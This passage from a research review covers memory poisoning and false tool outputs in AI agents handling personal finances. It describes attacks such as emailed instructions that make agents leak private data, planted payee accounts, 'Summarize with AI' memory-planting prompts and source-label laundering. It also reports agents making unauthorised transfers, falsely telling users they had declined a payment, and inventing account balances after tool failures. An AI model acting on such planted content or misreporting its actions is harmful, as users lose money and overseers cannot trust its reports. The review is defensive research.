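Rejecting genuine information could do more harm in personal finances. The strictest version rejects any item that seems too likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and it marks down items that come from outsiders or contradict earlier ones. A landlord's genuine notice of a new bank account may do badly on all three criteria. The simulated week included changes such as a rescheduled client demonstration, but missing one of those is usually less serious than sending rent to a closed account.

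AM-Sentry's middle version has the opposite problem. It calculates an item's risk as

risk = t(1 − o),

where t depends on the type of item and o on how trustworthy its origin is. An instruction has a t of 1, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. The agent rejects items with a risk of 0.6 or more. The risk of a fact is therefore always zero, even if it comes from an anonymous email. There is a separate test of usefulness, which gives a weight of 0.6 to future use and 0.4 to reliability and requires a score above 0.4. A fact that looks essential scores 0.6 even if its reliability is zero. A false account number could pass both tests easily.

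### Instructions or false facts?

Strictly, only a planted fact is a false record, but most of these attacks rely at least partly on instructions. In Trojan Hippo, Das and colleagues emailed an instruction that the agent kept in memory. When the user later discussed a sensitive subject such as money or health, the agent sent the user's private information to the attacker. This worked up to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and could still work after 100 ordinary sessions. The instruction needn't misstate anything about the user's finances, so comparing it with bank records wouldn't expose it.

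The ElizaOS attacks also planted instructions, though the made-up conversation was a false record of what people had said. MemGhost used an instruction to get a false fact or preference into the agent's memory. A filter might catch the instruction in the email, but once the agent has saved the new Zelle limit, its memory contains only an ordinary-looking note.

One version of GhostWriter's emails gave direct orders, while the other mixed false facts with polite requests, such as introducing a new colleague and asking the user to include her in client emails. A filter that used a ChatGPT model flagged 85% of the direct emails but only 6% of the polite ones. The 60% success rate comes mainly from the polite version, so it doesn't measure how often false facts succeed without a request.

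MPBench's plausible false statements come closest to plain false facts, but some contain advice. One document states that re-entering a password on an outside website "is standard procedure". A false account balance wouldn't tell the agent to do anything, and might be easier or harder to plant. The earlier experiment with Australia's capital used plain facts, but the researchers put them in memory themselves. So there is little evidence on how often a stranger could get a plain false fact about someone's money into an agent's memory. MPBench's rates of 8% and 65% are too far apart to suggest a typical figure.

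### What people have seen in use

Companies have already tried to plant memories in people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt promoted a financial blog as the "go-to source" for cryptocurrency and finance.

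Microsoft counted only attempts. Its report doesn't give the number of people who clicked or the number of assistants that saved the recommendation, so there is no real-world success rate to compare with MemGhost's 87.5%. Microsoft also notes that the results varied between assistants and over time. The count covers only the links Microsoft examined, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

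Real businesses have planted instructions telling AI assistants to trust a source. These instructions contained no false details about anyone's finances, but they could still lead to false records later. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust strangers' comments on it.

Das and colleagues report that security researchers have also demonstrated memory attacks on commercial products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in which a shared document causes an assistant to change its memory days later. In June 2026, it credited three outside researchers whose reports informed the example. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work outside a simulated office, but not that criminals are using them.

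The "Summarize with AI" buttons would also bypass a rule that an agent save only what its user tells it to. Clicking one puts the company's text in the box where the user normally types, so the assistant may treat the text as the user's own request.

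## Do AI agents notice when a record they retrieve is wrong?

A false record does less harm if the agent that retrieves it recognises the error, or at least tells the user something looks odd. To test whether agents do this, researchers let an agent call a tool, such as a web search, and secretly change the tool's reply. The agents often repeated the false value and seldom warned anyone, sometimes even when their own reasoning contained the right answer.

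### The overreliance study

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions while another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer. For summaries, the agents sent papers and novels to a sub-agent, another model that reads a document and reports back, and the researchers put one false claim in each report. For arithmetic, the agents ran code on 300 problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, sometimes also reversing its sign. The rest of each reply stayed the same, so the agents saw no error message or hidden instruction.

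The main measure is the adoption rate, or how often an agent's final answer repeats a corrupted value that a tool returned. A high rate isn't always a fault, because people give agents tools to look up things the model doesn't know. The researchers therefore also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model usually answers correctly without the tool. For example, all 14 models know that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered search results.

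| Tool | What the researchers changed | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search | The answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a true one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added to the true ones | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | A number wrong by up to a factor of two | 35.5% | 33.5% |
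| Code | A number wrong by more than that | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The agents were much better at rejecting unrelated answers than plausible wrong ones. When the search results gave Germany's chancellor as "11", few agents repeated it, though they accepted unrelated values like this about one time in eight. When the results named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, the answer was plausible but out of date, as a stale record is. A false financial record can be plausible too, such as one that gives a thief's account number with the right number of digits.

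Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4 adopted plausible false answers 52.0% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2% and Grok 4.6 48.9%. With so few questions, the differences between the models mean little. The models gave up a correct answer between 33% and 40% of the time (the override rate).

In the arithmetic test, the agents adopted 56.3% of wrong numbers that kept the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of wrong numbers on addition and 57.1% on logarithms. The addition result is mildly encouraging for an agent that adds up spending, but those problems had only two numbers to add, and a model can't immediately check a total of 80 transactions.

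Errors become more likely when a task needs several tools. In a further test, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when both tools returned correct values. When both returned false values, it fell to 26.2% for agents that got the fact from a sub-agent and 19.8% for agents that searched for it. This is roughly what two independent chances of error would produce. For example, agents using the sub-agent adopted 49.1% of the false facts and 55.0% of the false calculations, which would leave about 23% of answers free of both. Whether a user can afford a holiday may depend on a balance, a payday and a dozen bills, any of which could be wrong.

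### Why private facts are harder

A model can check claims about Australia's capital or Albert II against its training data, but that data doesn't contain a user's bank balance or a landlord's account number. Yang and colleagues didn't test private facts, but they found that agents adopted false claims more often when the model's training data was less useful for checking them. The agents adopted 59.7% of plausible false answers about facts that never change and 76.6% of those about facts that change quickly. They adopted 24.0% of the false claims about well-known older papers and 55.4% of those about papers published after the models' training data ended.

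The closest test to looking up a private record may be one that used 60 multiple-choice questions about long texts. The agent saw the question and could ask for a report of eight to ten sentences, in which the researchers had changed one decisive sentence. The seven models tested chose the false answer 94.7% of the time. Without the report, they answered only about 40% of these four-option questions correctly, so they had little other information to rely on.

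Believing a private record is usually sensible. If the bank feed gives a balance of $612, the agent should normally repeat $612, and an agent that doubted every entry would be useless. A high adoption rate is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgment with private facts than with Laika. A high rate still means that the agent's own judgment provides very little protection against a planted record with a believable amount.

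### Doubt without a warning

Agents sometimes notice a problem and repeat the false value anyway. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models gave the false number as their answer, 88% to 96% of the reasoning traces mentioned a conflict, and 64% to 73% included the correct number.

The first of these ranges probably overstates how often the models doubted the record, because a remark about rounding or formatting also counted as a conflict. The appearance of the correct number is stronger evidence that they noticed the error. It is less clear whether other models do the same. The reasoning of two GPT models mentioned a conflict in no more than 15% of such runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of that reasoning.

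The models rarely told users about these doubts. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a false value included a warning that the tool might be unreliable. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

One possible reason is that the arithmetic prompt told agents to use the code tool, which they may have read as an instruction to report whatever it returned. Adoption in this test did fall from 40.2% to 1.8% when the researchers put the same false number in the user's message and gave the agent no tool. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the same change made almost no difference to adoption on questions that agents had answered by searching.

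The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models during the arithmetic test. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish true outputs from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The activity apparently contained the information needed for a warning, but the models didn't use it. We shouldn't expect a similar signal for an account number a model has never seen, because the model can't work out the correct number for comparison as it can with a sum.

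A warning would often be enough. If the agent tells the tenant that the landlord's account number has changed since last month, she can call the landlord, even if the agent doesn't know which number is right.

### What the remedies achieved and cost

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" tells the agent to check a result against what it already knows and the terms of the task. "Verify" tells it to look for independent evidence if the result conflicts with either. "Disclose" tells it to explain any conflict to the user.

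| Instruction | Search: accuracy with true results | Search: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy with true reports | Sub-agent: adoption | Code: adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 63.7% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 66.4% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Accuracy with true code outputs stayed at 99.8% or higher throughout. Verify offers the best trade-off, since it lowered adoption of false information a little with almost no loss of accuracy. Compare lowered adoption more in two of the three tests but also made agents reject true information. In the search test, it reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were true and adoption by 7.8 points when they were false. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, Compare would help overall only if more than about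 30% of results were false. Bank records are probably wrong far less often than that, though paying a thief is usually worse than doubting a true record.

Verify has a more basic weakness with private facts. The agent follows it only after noticing a conflict with its own knowledge or with the task, and a believable false account number conflicts with neither. In the comparable case of the recent papers, agents adopted false claims 58% of the time, both with Verify and with no instruction.

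The search test also put Verify at a disadvantage. An agent that searched again found the same false answer, because the researchers had altered those results too. The instruction might work better where the agent can reach an unaltered second source.

Labels and training did less to stop agents from adopting false answers. When the researchers marked every search result as having low reliability and told agents to consider the label, the agents still adopted 70.3% of the false answers. The most successful training method lowered one Qwen model's adoption rate from 83.1% to 78.4%, with a small loss of accuracy. Another method raised the adoption rate of one of OpenAI's open models by 12 points. The training trials used only a few hundred examples each, so they don't rule out better results from training on a larger scale.

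Prompting can make agents much more suspicious of the data they retrieve, but it can also make them less accurate when nothing is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs in which a data source failed without an error message. When the models were prompted to run a check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But accuracy when nothing was wrong also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

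The paper proposes that the program around the model enforce invariants, which are rules that correct data must satisfy. The best of the six methods it compares left at most 1.4% of answers wrong, and accuracy on good data stayed above 95%. A bank feed has some rules of this kind, such as that the transactions must add up to the change in the balance, but a wrong account number for a new payee would not break any of them.

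Most of these studies don't report how often agents raise false alarms. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) does, based on 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated something as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong. If a false value turned up in 2% of ordinary tasks, agents would raise roughly 22 false alarms for each correct one at these rates. Telling the agent in the prompt to check each result didn't improve detection.

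### When a second attempt helps

If a tool returns a wrong answer because of a temporary fault, the agent may only need to ask again. Tao and Yin (2026) studied agents that analyse small tables of data in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, changes what the tool reports about a table but not the table itself. In one example, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue, and the tool returns the right amount with the wrong store's name. Checking whether the amount is reasonable won't reveal the error, because only the name is wrong.

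Agents running a GPT model succeeded on 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when their tools returned unaltered replies. With tools that could return altered replies, their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the software around the model. In 14% to 26% of these runs, the agent never received an altered reply, so the drop was larger in the runs where it did.

Tao and Yin then compared ways of recovering, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and a tool that gave a false reply only once. A single attempt succeeded on 89% of the tasks. A fresh second attempt, without any mention of checking, succeeded on all of them but raised the average time from 17 to 36 seconds. When the second attempt began with the first answer and an instruction to verify it, the model succeeded on only 90%. Seeing the earlier answer may have made the model more likely to accept it.

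The fresh attempt did so well because the tool was returning true data by then. In a separate test with public data, the researchers controlled what the agent saw the second time. All 48 repeat attempts succeeded when the tool returned true data, and none of 48 succeeded when it kept returning false data. Asking the agent to review its earlier work gave nearly the same results, with 47 successes when the data was true and none when it was false.

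In a larger set of 1,572 runs, false replies could recur. In 101 of these runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had also returned false data.

Fetching a record again will help if a connection dropped or a program misread a field, but if a credit file wrongly includes a stranger's loan, the bureau will send the same loan every time.

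An agent can do worse with a tool that keeps returning false information than with no tool. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (June 2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave agents true evidence, misleading evidence or none, and scored how closely their answers matched the right one, out of 100. A small Qwen model scored 44.8 with true evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading evidence. GPT-4o, a stronger but old model, scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches returned true evidence, the Qwen model's score recovered to 39.1.

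The comparison with having no tool works differently for private facts, because an agent without a bank feed can't guess the balance and can only say that it doesn't know. That is still better than a wrong balance for someone about to write a cheque.

### Conflicts the agent has already seen

In the experiments so far, an agent usually received one false reply and had to suspect that it was wrong. Sometimes an agent has two records that contradict each other, which ought to make the error easier to notice. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means that it should stop or ask. A model passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always refuses fails every pair.

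Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. In one task, a file's own details give its version as 2024, but the official registry lists it as 2025. The models passed 28% of the pairs in this category on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40%. The models could generally do the work itself, and their success rate was 43 percentage points higher when the records agreed than when they needed to notice a disagreement and stop.

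In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool but carried on. In some of these tasks, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

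In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then told the user it had declined. A user who relied on that message would have no reason to look for the payment.

### Invented values

Agents can also create a false record when a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) used made-up company systems in 16 areas, including banking. In its example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns a string of garbled characters. An honest agent reports that it couldn't read the balance, while a dishonest one might reply that the balance is $4,182.30.

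Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest answer in 14.1% of the main tests. Dishonest answers included invented values, unusable values passed on as good, and false excuses for not answering. The rate depended largely on whether the tool reported the failure. When the tool's reply included an error status, the model was never dishonest. When the reply had a success status but the value was blacked out, the model was dishonest 45.3% of the time, and for expired data the rate was 18.6%.

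If a bank connection fails and an app keeps showing old transactions, it hides the failure from both the agent and the user. The simplest remedy is for the app to report the error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to agents that accept faulty data when they first see it. Between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, and having a second model monitor the agent reduced the number.

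Sethi and colleagues also tested a simple change to the prompt, requiring the model to state before each answer whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Every retrieval in the test failed, though, so the result doesn't show how often the rule would make a model reject good data. The rule also wouldn't catch a believable but false balance, since the retrieval itself would have succeeded.

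### Tests on financial records

Most of the tasks above concern trivia, arithmetic or office work. A few researchers have used financial data, though none of the tests described here uses a person's credit report.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) is the study closest to the rent bill example. Srivastava and Paul, who work at Gordon AI, tested their own fraud detectors on simulated agent payments modelled on real ones. The detectors flagged 6% of cases where someone had substituted a different payee, about the same as the 6.5% of honest cases they flagged. They caught only 3% of overcharges, because honest prices in the data also varied a lot.

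Accidental double payments were easier to detect, and the detectors flagged 410 of 411. Human review would cost 143 times the median real payment, which was less than a cent, but a phone call is worth the cost when the payment is a month's rent.

Detectors that watch payments did poorly on substituted payees, though an agent with last month's bill might do better. In Srivastava and Paul's design, the agent never sees the substitution.

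*ReguSim* (2026) tests how well language models find manipulated trades in simulated market records. Claude Fable did best of the models on three kinds of manipulation, scoring between 73% and 84% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, beat every language model by 18 to 29 points. It needs labelled examples to learn from, which households rarely have. Banks and aggregators do have them, so they may be better off using a method like this to flag suspicious records and a language model to explain the flags.

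Two other benchmarks use ordinary business paperwork. *FinBalance* (2026) contains 710 sets of accounting documents. In 230 of them, the documents contradict themselves, and the agent should flag the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. Because almost a third of the sets are false, an agent would have higher precision on this test than on records that are less often false.

In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent compares six suppliers' invoices with the purchase orders and delivery receipts, and may enter only the invoices that match. In one version, a correction to a receipt means that an invoice no longer matches. The graders check which invoices the agent entered, so they can catch an agent that expresses doubt about an invoice but enters it anyway. This test may not carry over well to personal records, because few households have purchase orders for expenses such as rent.

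Financial agents may also not benefit from checking their own work. Tao and Yin cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who gave investment agents manipulated data and found that detecting the manipulation did not necessarily improve the agents' recommendations.

The experiments on false replies also leave out the newest models. The most recent ones they cover are from the generation of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. These will probably resist false trivia and bad arithmetic better, but it is less certain that they will stop when records conflict. In AgentAbstain, successive Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, by 13 and 22 points respectively, while successive GPT-5 models got better at completing tasks but worse at stopping.

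## Can a false record be recognised by its wording or its source?

Agents often repeat a false record once they have retrieved it, so it would be better to catch it earlier. A program can check a record's wording before the agent saves it, or favour records from trusted sources when the agent searches its memory. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested both methods on the same false records using Aegis, open-source memory software from Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs. The results are mostly bad for Aegis, although the company has a reason to favour its own product.

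### Plain false statements

The false records were added to LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but in a false exchange the assistant said there were 15. The exchanges contained no instructions, and nobody had tuned them to fool the search. They did reuse the question's wording, so an attacker would need to know roughly what the user would ask. Financial requests aren't hard to predict, since most tenants will eventually ask an agent to pay the rent.

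The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the accuracy of the agent's answers from 0.850 to 0.300. For every question, a false exchange came first in the search results. On average, three of the 15 memories that the agent read before answering were false.

Before saving an item, Aegis checks its format, searches it for secrets such as passwords and for phrases typical of attacks, and can also use a language model to assess it. This filter refused none of the 360 false exchanges, although it flagged 83% of 250 indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

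Aegis is a fairly good filter for injected instructions and did nothing about false facts, but the contrast is a little less clear than it looks. Aegis can flag an item and still save it, so refusals are a stricter measure than flags, although Karunanidhi describes the false exchanges as passing without a flag. Much of the 83% comes from the search for secrets, which alone would have caught 155 of the 208 injections because the attackers' text contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. The paper's abstract gives a false positive rate of 1.5% alongside the 83%, but that rate is for a version of the filter without the language model. The full filter flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks.

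The fall in accuracy may differ in other software. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) found that attackers could poison all five memory systems it tested, but the effects on the agents' later behaviour varied widely.

### Why the text is not enough

Karunanidhi argues that no filter of this kind could have done much better, because the text of a record doesn't show whether it is false. A filter could detect that "15 playlists" is wrong only if it had access to the user's actual number of playlists, and an agent with such a filter wouldn't need the memory.

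The note "Your rent is $1,450 a month" can be true for one person and false for another. A filter that reads only the note, however sophisticated, has to treat both copies alike. If it flags the false one, it also flags the true one, so for notes with this wording its recall equals its false positive rate, and its precision equals the base rate of false notes. If 2% of such notes are false, 98% of the notes it flags will be true.

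Wording can help identify a false record only if false records tend to be worded differently from true ones. Whether they do depends on how they became false.

### What wording can still betray

Some errors can be detected from the record itself. Payment card numbers include a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a program can detect any single mistyped digit. A bill is wrong, whoever sent it, if it is dated 31 February or its items don't add up to its total. An old date suggests that a balance may be out of date. But another person's loan listed in the user's credit file by mistake looks like any other loan, and a note about a debt to the user's parents reads the same before and after the user repays it.

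Careless wording can also expose a planted record. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as an office assistant that kept details such as suppliers' payout accounts. About half of the planted documents bluntly told the agent to ignore an earlier setting, while the rest simply stated a new value. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, saved something from every planted document. The other five saved something from only 12% of the documents that told them to ignore a setting, but from 53% of those that just stated a new value.

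Some of this caution had little to do with spotting falsehoods, because GPT-6 Luna seems to have avoided account numbers in general. It saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived in outside documents, though it saved something from 37 of the 50 plain planted documents. Motwani also tried a keyword filter, but it made no difference for any model because the text that lasted was the agent's own notes.

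An attacker who knows which clue a filter looks for can leave that clue out. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. The defence cut the success rate of a published attack from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from detecting that each planted document began with the target question, word for word. When the researchers removed the question and gave the documents ordinary titles, the filter blocked none of 500. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% without it.

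More general clues haven't worked much better. Some filters look for awkward text by using a language model to measure how unpredictable each word is. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested this on financial passages and found that the planted ones were more fluent than the genuine ones. The usual filter therefore missed them all, and a filter that rejected fluent text would have removed some of the most reliable passages.

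Writing style is better evidence of who wrote something than of whether it is true. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, found that people write differently when they are trying to deceive, while a language model's style stays the same whatever the purpose. An agent might notice that an email doesn't sound like the landlord, but it loses that clue if the landlord also drafts emails with a language model. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a review of earlier work, adds that style can help detect deception only when the new text is similar to the examples the detector learned from.

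Models may also have learned to recognise a particular kind of falsehood. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), language models rated real news as clearly more credible than false claims from fact-checkers' archives, but the difference was much smaller when the false items were machine-written. The two collections differed in format and source, so machine authorship may not fully explain the smaller difference.

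The most suspicious-looking record may not be the harmful one. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. A harmless one scored highest on measures such as odd wording and relevance to the task, while a routine-looking one supplied an attacker's payment address. The researchers identified the harmful memory by neutralising one memory at a time and rerunning the task. This test shows which record changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether that record is false, because a landlord's genuine new account number would also change it.

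Outside evidence helps much more than a closer reading of the text. In *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), a Llama model working on its own flagged 53% of false headlines and 31% of true ones. With retrieved evidence, it flagged 99.8% of the false ones and 15% of the true ones.

### Trust scores that depend on the text

Some systems combine several such clues into a trust score and save only the items above a threshold. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, using an agent that looks up hospital patients' records. Attackers tried to plant a note telling the agent to use patient B's number whenever someone asked about patient A, which would have much the same effect as a loan in the wrong person's credit file. The score, from 0 to 1, reflected checks such as whether the agent's computer code was safe and relevant to the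 question, and whether the text contained known attack phrases.

When GPT-4o-mini ran the agent and judged the entries, the system rejected all 23 that reached the scoring stage, which kept the memory safe but left it empty. The evaluation traced only two of the 23 to attacks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of which were planted. All 82 had a perfect score of 1.0, so no threshold could have separated the planted entries from the genuine ones.

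Both models are old, and a better judge would give more varied scores. But a similar problem appears in Louck (2026), *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, where a language model scored each item from 0 to 100 for how malicious it looked. Louck varied the score at which the system blocked an item:

| Blocking score | Legitimate actions blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
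| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 4% |
| 20 | 15% | 19% |
| 50 | 11% | 22% |
| 75 | 0% | 26% |
| 100 | 0% | 56% |

The figures in the middle column are rough estimates because the test included only 27 legitimate actions. Still, a user would probably not accept any of these settings for payments. A score of 5 blocks two-thirds of legitimate actions, and a score of 20 lets through nearly one in five attacks.

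### Ranking by source

Aegis also uses a record's source. It labels records from the user's own conversations as trusted, and records from web pages, tool results and other agents' messages as untrusted. The label describes only the channel through which a record arrived, so the software can assign it without knowing whether the content is true.

When the agent searches its memory, Aegis gives each record a score. The full formula has five terms, but three of them don't matter here if we assume they are equal for the records being compared. The rest is

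score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust).

Similarity measures how closely a record matches the question, with 1 as the maximum. Trust is 0.7 for the user's conversations and 0 for untrusted records.

Suppose a false record from an untrusted source matches the question better than the true one, by a lead of d. The false record gains (similarity weight × d) from its better match, and the true one gains (trust weight × 0.7) from its source. The true record therefore ranks higher only if

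d < (trust weight × 0.7) ÷ similarity weight.

Aegis had a default trust weight of 0.15 and a default similarity weight of 0.60, so it could overcome a similarity lead of at most 0.15 × 0.7 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false exchanges echoed the question, which gave them a lead of 0.32. This was too large for the default setting to overcome, and accuracy was 0.317, compared with 0.300 with no defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the limit to 0.35 × 0.7 ÷ 0.45 = 0.544. The table shows the effect on a true record with a similarity of 0.50 (an invented figure) and a false one with 0.82.

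| Weights | True record's score | False record's score | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity 0.60, trust 0.15 | 0.300 + 0.105 = 0.405 | 0.492 | False |
| Similarity 0.45, trust 0.35 | 0.225 + 0.245 = 0.470 | 0.369 | True |

With the new weights, a false exchange came first for only 2% of the questions. Accuracy rose to 0.475 but stayed far below 0.850, partly because false exchanges still made up about 9% of what the agent read.

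Similarity search does not by itself rank a true record above a false one, because it measures what a text is about. Mohanty and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one number in a document left the old and new versions with a similarity above 0.999. Two bills that differ only in the account number would get nearly identical scores in such a search.

A planted record doesn't always match a question better than a genuine one. Sunil and colleagues found that their attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when the agent's memory was empty, but less than 7% of the time when it already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. The agent searched its memory by comparing spelling, and the planted records contained a second patient's number, which made them a worse match for an ordinary question. The attack succeeded 38% of the time when the researchers let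 the agent read ten records instead of three and planted four instead of two.

### What a strong preference costs

The limit of 0.544 is so high that it nearly shuts out untrusted records. An untrusted record with a similarity of 0.60 ranks below every trusted record with a similarity above 0.056. The agent reads only the top 15 of about 250 records, so it will miss the untrusted record if 15 trusted records are even loosely related to the question.

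To measure the downside of trust ranking, Karunanidhi removed the false exchanges and labelled the exchanges that contained the true answers as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without trust ranking to 0.042 with the stronger ranking, and none of the exchanges with true answers reached the agent for any of the 120 questions. The agent nearly always said it didn't know, which is better than giving a wrong answer. But if the tenant's landlord really had changed banks and emailed her the details, her agent wouldn't be able to find the email.

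Karunanidhi calls this a constructed worst case and expects the loss to be roughly proportional to the share of useful evidence that comes from untrusted sources. If that share is 10%, the agent would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could have answered. The share could be much higher for household finances, because bills, renewal notices and changes of terms come from other people.

In a more favourable test, which mixed the false exchanges with harmless untrusted ones unrelated to the answers, the stronger ranking raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This gain probably overstates the ranking's effect on false exchanges, because the ranking also removed irrelevant material that could have distracted the agent.

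Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, because any weight strong enough to beat an attacker who can imitate the question would also shut out genuine untrusted records. The arithmetic partly supports this, but the study tried only two settings with one search model. The limit needs to be above 0.32 to beat these attacks. At a limit of 0.33, an untrusted record with a similarity of 0.60 would rank below only those trusted records with a similarity above 0.27, and the number of those depends on the memory. A setting in between might be tolerable against this attacker, but the attacker could then write a closer match.

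Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a system that first removes records an agent has no permission to read, then scales each remaining record's score by trust, so that weak evidence ranks lower but stays in the results. An agent that reads only the first 15 results will still miss a record ranked sixteenth.

Karunanidhi proposes a quota instead. The software would reserve a set number of places in the search results for untrusted records, which could fill no others. Karunanidhi hasn't built or tested this. In the original experiment, false exchanges took about three of the 15 places, so a quota of three would have let them all in. A quota of one would have been better, unless the true answer also came from an untrusted source, because the false exchange was the closer match and would probably have taken the only place. A quota would keep genuine outside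 records from being left out of the results, but the agent would still have to decide whether to believe them.

### How an untrusted origin disappears

Ranking by source also depends on the source labels staying correct. Louck describes three ways they can fail, and calls all of them laundering. The agent's own summary can drop the source. A trusted tool can repeat text that an attacker wrote, so that it seems to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant several records that agree with each other, much as one fraud ring's sham companies vouched for its invented borrowers.

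False documents made to agree with each other can be very persuasive. Mohanty and colleagues had three language models from different companies read the same five documents and vote on answers. When all five documents were false, the models gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time, and their agreement was 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. That agreement wasn't independent confirmation, because the models all relied on the same documents.

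Louck also offers a proof for a simplified memory with three slots and at most two sessions, which is small enough for a computer to check every reachable state. If the system uses a record's text, or a trail of sources that rewriting can erase, to decide what an agent may do, an attacker can succeed in three steps: save an untrusted item, have the agent paraphrase it, and wait for the agent to act. If the system permanently records each item's origin when the item is written, the check finds no successful attack in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

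The negative half of the proof is almost true by definition, since a system can't rely on clues the attacker can erase. The positive half is more useful because it gives a rule that works, at least in the simplified memory. Louck extends it to larger memories with an argument that is partly machine-checked and partly done by hand.

### Fixing the origin at the start

Under Louck's rule, the program around the model labels each item with the channel it came through, and neither the model nor the item's text can change that label. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted, including summaries and the results of tools that used it. The agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that payment. The approval names the payee and the amount and works only once, so nobody can switch the payee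 afterwards.

Louck tested the rule on eight models. Without a defence, 68% of the laundering attacks succeeded. A system that tracked where each item came from, but trusted items whose origin was unclear, still let through 47% of the attacks. When each item's origin was fixed at the start, none of the 192 attempts succeeded for any of the three kinds of laundering. The agents still carried out every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed.

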